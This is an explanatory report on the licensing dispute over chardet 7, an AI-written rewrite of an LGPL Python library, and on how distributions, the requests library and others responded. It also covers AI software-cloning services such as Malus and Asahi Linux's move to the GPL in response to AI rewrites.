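Debian's packagers don't seem to have announced a position. The August figure comes from NeuroDebian's *python3-chardet*, a page from a project that packages neuroscience software for Debian. Debian's delay is longer than usual but has a precedent. According to the upload log in Debian's *chardet*, packagers uploaded versions 4.0.0, 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 within three weeks of their release. But they skipped 5.0.0 and went nearly six months without a new version, with no license dispute to explain the gap.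 As of February, the same page still listed Mark Pilgrim as one of the package's uploaders, although others had made every upload in the log since 2014.

In *Request to update Chardet to v7 for 26.04*, a user asked Ubuntu to include the rewrite in its April release. According to the replies, it was too late for that release, and Ubuntu copies chardet from Debian unchanged. Somebody would first have to get version 7 into Debian, though Debian's experimental section would be enough.

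OpenEmbedded, which provides build instructions for Linux on embedded devices, included chardet 6.0 in its spring release, but the requests library printed a warning about any chardet version from 6.0.0 upwards. McGregor (2026), in *python3-requests*, proposed raising the limit and explained that it existed "Not for any real reason". The requests developers had set it before chardet 6 came out.

### requests and Airflow

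The requests project had raised its limit on chardet versions twice by the end of April. The first change, written on 22 February, allowed versions below 7. Blanchard released 6.0.0 that same day, so the change had nothing to do with the rewrite. The second change allowed versions below 8, which covers the whole 7.x series. It stops a warning but isn't a judgment about chardet's license.

A bigger change may have been under discussion. In early March, Foxboron linked to a comment on Requests issue 7223 and described it as a plan to go back to chardet as the project's only detector, now that version 7 had a permissive license. That would reverse the 2021 switch to charset-normalizer and bring the rewrite to a huge number of people who had never chosen it. The change doesn't seem to have happened, since *2.33.0* (2026), Requests' notes for its 25 March release, doesn't list a change of detector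 among the improvements and deprecations.

Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data-processing jobs, had helped bring about requests' 2021 switch to charset-normalizer. Its developers worked with charset-normalizer's creator and tested the library extensively before requests adopted it. If chardet's new license is valid, Airflow could depend on chardet again without breaking Apache's rules. But in March one of Airflow's developers saw no obvious action to take and treated the dispute as a case to watch. Airflow already had a detector with an acceptable license, so it had little reason to take even a small legal risk.

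### A rival's complaint

The maintainer of charset-normalizer took a firmer position, calling the relicensing disputed in a footnote to the project's description because of Pilgrim's objection and doubt about whether anyone can own AI-generated code. The description of a later version, 3.5.2, lists chardet's license as 0BSD but still labels it "disputed". Blanchard's move to 0BSD has largely dealt with the concern about ownership.

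According to the footnote, chardet also uses two of charset-normalizer's ideas "without acknowledgment". One is to discard every encoding in which the text won't decode. The other is a way of measuring how similar two encodings are, allegedly with the same algorithm and threshold. Copyright doesn't cover ideas like these, so the complaint is mainly about credit. If Claude had copied code from charset-normalizer, chardet would have to keep that project's MIT notice, and 0BSD would be the wrong license for the copied part. The footnote gives no example of copied code.

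### The Conservancy's inquiry

The Software Freedom Conservancy's analysis, led by bkuhn, is the only independent investigation known to have been announced. The Conservancy had apparently published no findings by early December 2026.

Kuhn's advice that commercial users call a lawyer is compatible with Fontana's more relaxed view, and Fontana pointed Fedora's mailing list to Kuhn's comment. Fontana was saying that, as of late March, nobody had identified protected expression that survived the rewrite. Kuhn wanted companies to be careful while the Conservancy kept looking. If the Conservancy looks for months and finds nothing, companies will have a better reason to trust the license than they have now.

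No lawsuit or formal legal notice over version 7 is publicly known. PyPI was still distributing the 7.x releases in the fall, so any request to remove them had failed.

### Is chardet any closer to the standard library?

The rewrite removed the obstacle that Blanchard blames for keeping chardet out of the Python standard library, but there is no sign that anyone has since formally proposed adding it.

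Licensing could still cause some trouble, because 0BSD is not one of the two licenses in the contribution guidance that Meeker quotes. Blanchard could also offer his own work under one of those two, the Apache License. It is less clear what that offer would mean for code that nobody owns, and Python's developers would have to decide whether they were comfortable accepting such code.

chardet's pace of development is now a problem too, as it was for requests in 2015. According to its changelog, chardet had six releases between 2 and 26 March 2026, and it had reached version 7.7.0 by October. Blanchard also plans to change a default in version 8.0, so that chardet will report plain ASCII text as Windows-1252. He would probably have to slow down and settle such choices before Python could include the library.

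### Does anyone maintain the LGPL version?

No active fork of the LGPL code seems to exist, and Monadic Sheep's offer to take over the project has not led to a known one. The last LGPL release in the changelog is 6.0.0.post1, a small correction that Blanchard published on the same day as 6.0.0. Version 7.0.0 replaced it eight days later.

Anyone who wants to fork the old code can start from chardet's repository. According to the project page, it now includes Pilgrim's early commits, which disappeared when he deleted his accounts and which Blanchard restored in a separate branch. For now, the distributions' packagers are most likely to fix a serious fault in the old code.

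It is also hard to tell how many people have moved to version 7. Blanchard's figure of 130 million downloads a month covers every version, as does GitHub's count of almost a million projects that depend on chardet, which a commenter mentioned in Foxboron's thread. Versions 6 and 7 require Python 3.10 or later, so some of those downloads, by users of older Python versions, must still be of 5.2.0 or earlier.

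### What a cautious user can do

Users worried about the dispute can stay on version 6, adopt version 7 or switch to charset-normalizer. The performance figures below come from chardet's own tests on 3,138 files, so they may favor chardet somewhat.

| | chardet 6.0.0 | chardet 7.7.0 | charset-normalizer 3.5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | LGPL | 0BSD, disputed | MIT |
| Correct encoding | 84.4% | 99.7% | 86.6% |
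| Correct language | 38.7% | 93.0% | 54.8% |
| Files per second | 9 | 3,125 | 2,438 |
| Can read text in pieces | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main risk | Nobody fixes new faults | The LGPL may still apply | More wrong answers |

A project can stay on version 6 with one line in its list of dependencies that limits chardet to versions below 7. This avoids the dispute, but the project keeps a slow detector that its maintainer has replaced. Version 6.0.0 was current for only eight days, so few people had time to find its bugs. Version 5.2.0 has been in use since 2023 and is several times faster than 6.0.0, but it makes many more mistakes.

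Adopting version 7 carries some technical risk as well as the legal risk. In Foxboron's thread, commenters objected that the project had merged about 15,000 lines after only three days, and one worried about undiscovered security flaws. Another replied that a Python library is unlikely to have the memory errors behind many serious attacks. Later releases have fixed many of the early bugs, but users should still test the new version on their own files. Version 7 may give different answers from 6.0.0 because by default it considers every encoding it supports, including those of old mainframes, while 6.0.0 considers only those common on the modern web. Programs can restore the narrower set with one option. Version 7 still accepts two older settings, for filtering languages and for the size of each piece of text, but ignores them.

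Simple programs can switch to charset-normalizer easily because it has a function designed to behave like chardet's. Programs that feed the detector a large file piece by piece would need more changes.

The right choice depends mostly on whether the user distributes software. Someone who runs chardet only on their own computers can choose the most accurate detector. A company that ships chardet to customers can use version 7 and follow the LGPL anyway, in case a court sides with Pilgrim.

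That precaution doesn't help Apache projects or companies that ban the LGPL. They stood to gain the most from the new license, but they also have the most to lose if it turns out to be invalid. Until the Conservancy reports or a court rules, charset-normalizer is the safer choice for them, though some may need version 7's accuracy enough to accept a small legal risk.

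## Who else has used AI to clone software, and how have projects reacted?

While chardet's users were deciding whether to trust version 7, a website called Malus, pronounced "malice", was selling similar rewrites of any open-source program a customer chose. Dylan Ayrey, who founded the security company Truffle Security, and Mike Nolan, a software architect at the United Nations Development Programme, run the site. According to PC Gamer's *In the long list of awful things AI might lead to*, customers pay a small fee and the service uses AI to recreate the program. The new version is supposed to be free of the original's license.

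### Is Malus a joke?

Ayrey and Nolan presented the idea at FOSDEM, an open-source conference in Brussels, a few weeks before Blanchard began his rewrite. According to Plagiarism Today's *Cleanroom as a Service* (2026), much of their talk was a history of copyright law, and they announced the service at the end. In the abstract of *Let's end open source together with this one simple trick*, they wrote that today's agents could recreate 90% of the open-source supply chain "in seconds". They gave no source for the 90%, and the time is an exaggeration for all but the smallest packages. In the Luxembourg experiment, agents typically took most of an hour to rewrite and repair a medium-sized program.

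The website reads like a parody of corporate marketing, with slogans such as "No attribution. No copyleft. No problems." Willison (2026), in *MALUS*, called it "brutal satire" but said it took him a moment to confirm it was a joke. *Could AI Reverse Engineer Open Source into the Public Domain* describes it as a mock site for a fake service.

404 Media's *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright* reports that Malus is satire but also fully functional, and that the company behind it is making money. Nolan, who also researches the political economy of open source, told 404 Media that anyone who pays gets the code. Nolan expected open-source developers to dismiss Malus if it were only a joke, as they had dismissed Nolan's research, because they thought they were too clever to end up "on the bad side of the layoffs".

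A working service is more persuasive than a talk, but it also does some of the damage Ayrey and Nolan warn about. In *Malus and the "Death of Opensource"*, a post on a Zig programming language forum, a developer who had just finished a small project described hesitating for the first time over how to publish it. The developer wanted to share code freely, "but only with humans".

### Who reads and who writes

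Malus borrows its legal strategy from the clean rooms that companies used to clone IBM's BIOS. Ayrey and Nolan gave Phoenix Technologies as their example. Slashdot's *AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright* (2026), an extract from the 404 Media article, credits Columbia Data Products with devising the method in 1982. Malus uses AI for the work of both teams, the one that reads the original and the one that writes the replacement.

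Accounts differ on how much of the original software the AI sees. 404 Media writes that Malus ingests the software, and the patent attorney Russ (2026), in *Can AI Legally Clone Open Source?*, describes pointing an agent at the project's content. But Tangermann, in *Devious New AI Tool “Clones” Software*, writes that AI tools can now reproduce a program's functions without exposure to its code. These accounts are compatible if one agent reads the program and gives only a description of it to a second agent, which writes the new version.

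That would be a stricter separation than Blanchard's, since he let the same model read several old files and write the new library. But Malus can hardly guarantee that its "robots independently recreate any open source project from scratch", because the model that writes the code may have been trained on the original, as Claude was on chardet. This is most likely for popular packages, which customers would most want to replace.

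Blanchard's process has two other advantages. He published his transcripts, so critics could find out what Claude had read, and a Malus customer who ended up in court would need similar records. He also knew the problem well enough to review the code, and he has kept fixing it, which a Malus customer may not be able to do.

Blanchard told 404 Media that he, too, was at first unsure whether Malus was satire, because he thought someone would probably build a real one eventually. As a professional programmer, he doesn't love the threat to the business of selling software, but he doubts that anyone can put "the genie back in the bottle".

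### Other clones

Ayrey and Nolan say that in 2025 the database company MongoDB used an AI agent to take thousands of lines from a copyleft project, recreated them with the coding tool Cursor, and released the result under the permissive Apache license. They say the prompts were still in the repository. They became interested in the subject because of this case.

Their abstract doesn't name the copyleft project or include a reply from MongoDB, so this remains an accusation. If it is true, MongoDB had a weaker moral position than Blanchard, who had written much of what he replaced. The prompts would also be better evidence than any similarity score, but a company that wanted to hide a rewrite would delete them. The known cases therefore come mostly from people who were open or careless, so they are a poor guide to how common the practice is.

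Some developers are cloning in the opposite direction, using AI to make open-source replacements for expensive commercial services. Tom's Hardware's *Disgruntled software developers start ambitious open-source revolt* describes one such project, OccupySaaS. Its targets include Auth0, which handles logins, and Salesforce, which companies use to keep track of customers. Hong would presumably approve of this, as with GNU's work on UNIX.

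### Why Asahi Linux gave up the MIT license

Asahi Linux has made the most prominent change in response to AI rewriting. Its developers work out how the chips in Apple's computers behave and write the software Linux needs to run on them. Under the project's *Copyright policy*, the developers usually chose a permissive license such as MIT so that other projects, particularly the BSD systems (the free descendants of Berkeley's UNIX), could reuse their work.

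In November 2026, Asahi Linux announced in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it was moving all its repositories to version 2 or later of the GPL. In an explanation quoted by Slashdot, the project said it had learned "some time ago" of several attempts to hijack its work, replace the project and make money from Linux on Apple's computers. It said that in some extreme cases, people had taken unfinished code from developers' personal copies of the repositories and either published it without credit or "lazily rewritten" it with a language model to hide its origin.

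Asahi named nobody, so outsiders can't easily check the accusation. As background, the Linux news site It's FOSS mentions two recent AI-assisted forks, Gravity Linux and Aurora Silicon, which has adapted Asahi's graphics driver. Asahi's announcement mentions neither. It's FOSS adds that Gravity is open source, sells nothing and openly credits its use of AI, so it doesn't match the behavior Asahi describes.

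Asahi's developers also wrote that the MIT license "explicitly allows this", which is only partly true. Anyone who removed the copyright notice was already breaking the license. But the notice gave individual developers little credit, because Asahi's policy was not to list authors in source files.

It's FOSS points out that Asahi hasn't said whether every past contributor agreed to the change. Asahi probably doesn't need their agreement, because the MIT license lets anyone include the code in a GPL program as long as the notice stays with it. This makes moving from a permissive license to copyleft much easier than the opposite move, which Blanchard wanted to make. But Asahi can't withdraw permission it has already given, so everything it published under the MIT license remains available on those terms, including to the people it accuses.

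### What can the GPL add?

Asahi compares its position to that of Wine, which lets people run Windows programs on Linux. Wine's developers replaced the MIT license with the LGPL in 2002 because companies had sold closed products built from its code. Linuxiac's *Asahi Linux Moves from MIT to GPL Licensing, Expands M3 Support* (2026) reports that Asahi hopes its own change will also keep improvements available to everyone. Copyleft is well suited to Wine's problem, since those companies used its actual code, but Asahi also has to deal with rewrites.

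The GPL can still help against a careless rewrite. If someone has a model rename everything and rearrange a few functions, the result is probably a derivative work, and JPlag would often detect it. Under the MIT license, Asahi could win such a case and get little more than a restored copyright notice, whereas under the GPL a company that wants a closed product has much more to lose. The news site It's FOSS adds that copying is easier to spot when the copy's source is public, but this helps only if the copier obeys the license.

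The GPL can't stop a thorough reimplementation, which is a particular problem for Asahi because so much of its work is discovering facts. For example, each Thunderbolt port on these computers has its own controller, which Linux resets by changing a few bits in the middle of a memory region that belongs to Apple's power manager. According to the progress report, no other part of the hardware works quite like this, and the developers took some time to realize that these apparently random changes weren't noise. Sven, the developer responsible, worked on Thunderbolt for nearly five years alongside other tasks. Copyright covers his driver but not the fact that those bits reset the controller. Once that fact is public, anyone can give it to an agent and ask for a new driver.

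The GPL also allows two of the things Asahi complains about, since anyone may sell GPL software or use it to build a rival project if they share the source code. David Heinemeier Hansson created Omarchy, a Linux system built around AI agents, and had called for an agent-driven effort to finish support for Apple's newer chips. In *First We Take Manhattan*, he told Prakash (2026) that he thought the license change might be a response to Omarchy but that it "doesn't matter". The Linux kernel is already under the GPL, and Omarchy publishes its changes to the kernel.

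The change therefore adds little for the kernel. It matters more for Asahi's separate programs, such as m1n1, which starts the computer and hands over to the operating system. The graphics drivers may be an exception. Asahi contributes them to Mesa, a graphics library that mostly uses the MIT license, and Asahi's earlier policy was to follow the license of whatever project it contributed to.

Asahi Linux bans AI-generated contributions, which makes its GPL code easier to defend. Contributors who rely on what the board calls "Slop Generators" get one warning and then a permanent ban. If contributors follow the rules, human authors wrote all the code and can enforce the license.

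The switch to the GPL mainly hurts the BSD projects, which Asahi had chosen the MIT license to help. OpenBSD's support for Apple's chips relies on m1n1. Its developers can keep using m1n1 as a separate program, but if they copy new Asahi driver code into their kernel, they will have to accept the GPL's conditions, which BSD projects generally try to avoid. People who ignored the MIT license may well ignore the GPL too.

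It's FOSS believes Asahi is the first major project to adopt copyleft specifically because of AI-assisted laundering, and expects other projects that reverse-engineer hardware to follow. Earlier license changes were usually meant to stop cloud companies from reselling a project as a service.

### Tests, names, secrecy and new terms

Projects have other defenses, but none of them prevents an independent rewrite.

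| Measure | What it makes harder | What remains possible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private tests | Checking that a clone works | Writing new tests by running the program | Contributors can't fully check their own changes |
| Trademark | Distributing a clone under the same name | The same clone under another name | Someone has to police the name |
| Closed source | Giving an agent the code | Copying the program's visible behavior | Outside help and public inspection |
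| Restrictive license terms | Competing with the project's own code | Competing with newly written code | The program may no longer count as open source |

Tests matter because an agent can keep correcting its work until it passes them. *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2* (Willison, December 2025) describes how Willison tried to translate a library for reading web pages while putting in as little effort as possible. The translation took 4.5 hours and passed 9,200 public tests.

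The library's author, Emil Stenström, could not have prevented this by hiding the tests, because they came from a separate project, html5lib-tests. He had used them himself to guide the coding agents that wrote the original library. Private tests are therefore most useful for a program like SQLite, whose developers wrote their own. They suit a volunteer project less well. If chardet had kept its test files private, for example, users would have had to trust its accuracy figures.

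A trademark can protect a project's reputation from outsiders. A company that bought a clone of chardet from Malus could not safely call it chardet if someone owned and defended the name. But trademark law would have done little for Pilgrim, because the maintainer, not an outsider, kept the name. Forks often choose new names anyway. Aurora Silicon, for example, called its version of Asahi's graphics driver Borealis.

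Closing the source is the strongest protection against an agent that reads code, but also the most harmful to a project that depends on volunteers. Asahi's developers could do this on a small scale by keeping unfinished work private until they release it. This would stop others from publishing it first, but colleagues would have fewer chances to test it early.

Companies have also written stricter licenses. In 2018, MongoDB replaced the AGPL with its own license, which requires anyone who sells the database as a service to publish the software they use to run it. Fedora decided that this was not a free software license and stopped shipping the database. Sentry wrote a milder license that forbids competing products for two years and then becomes permissive. Neither license applies to a competitor that writes its own version.
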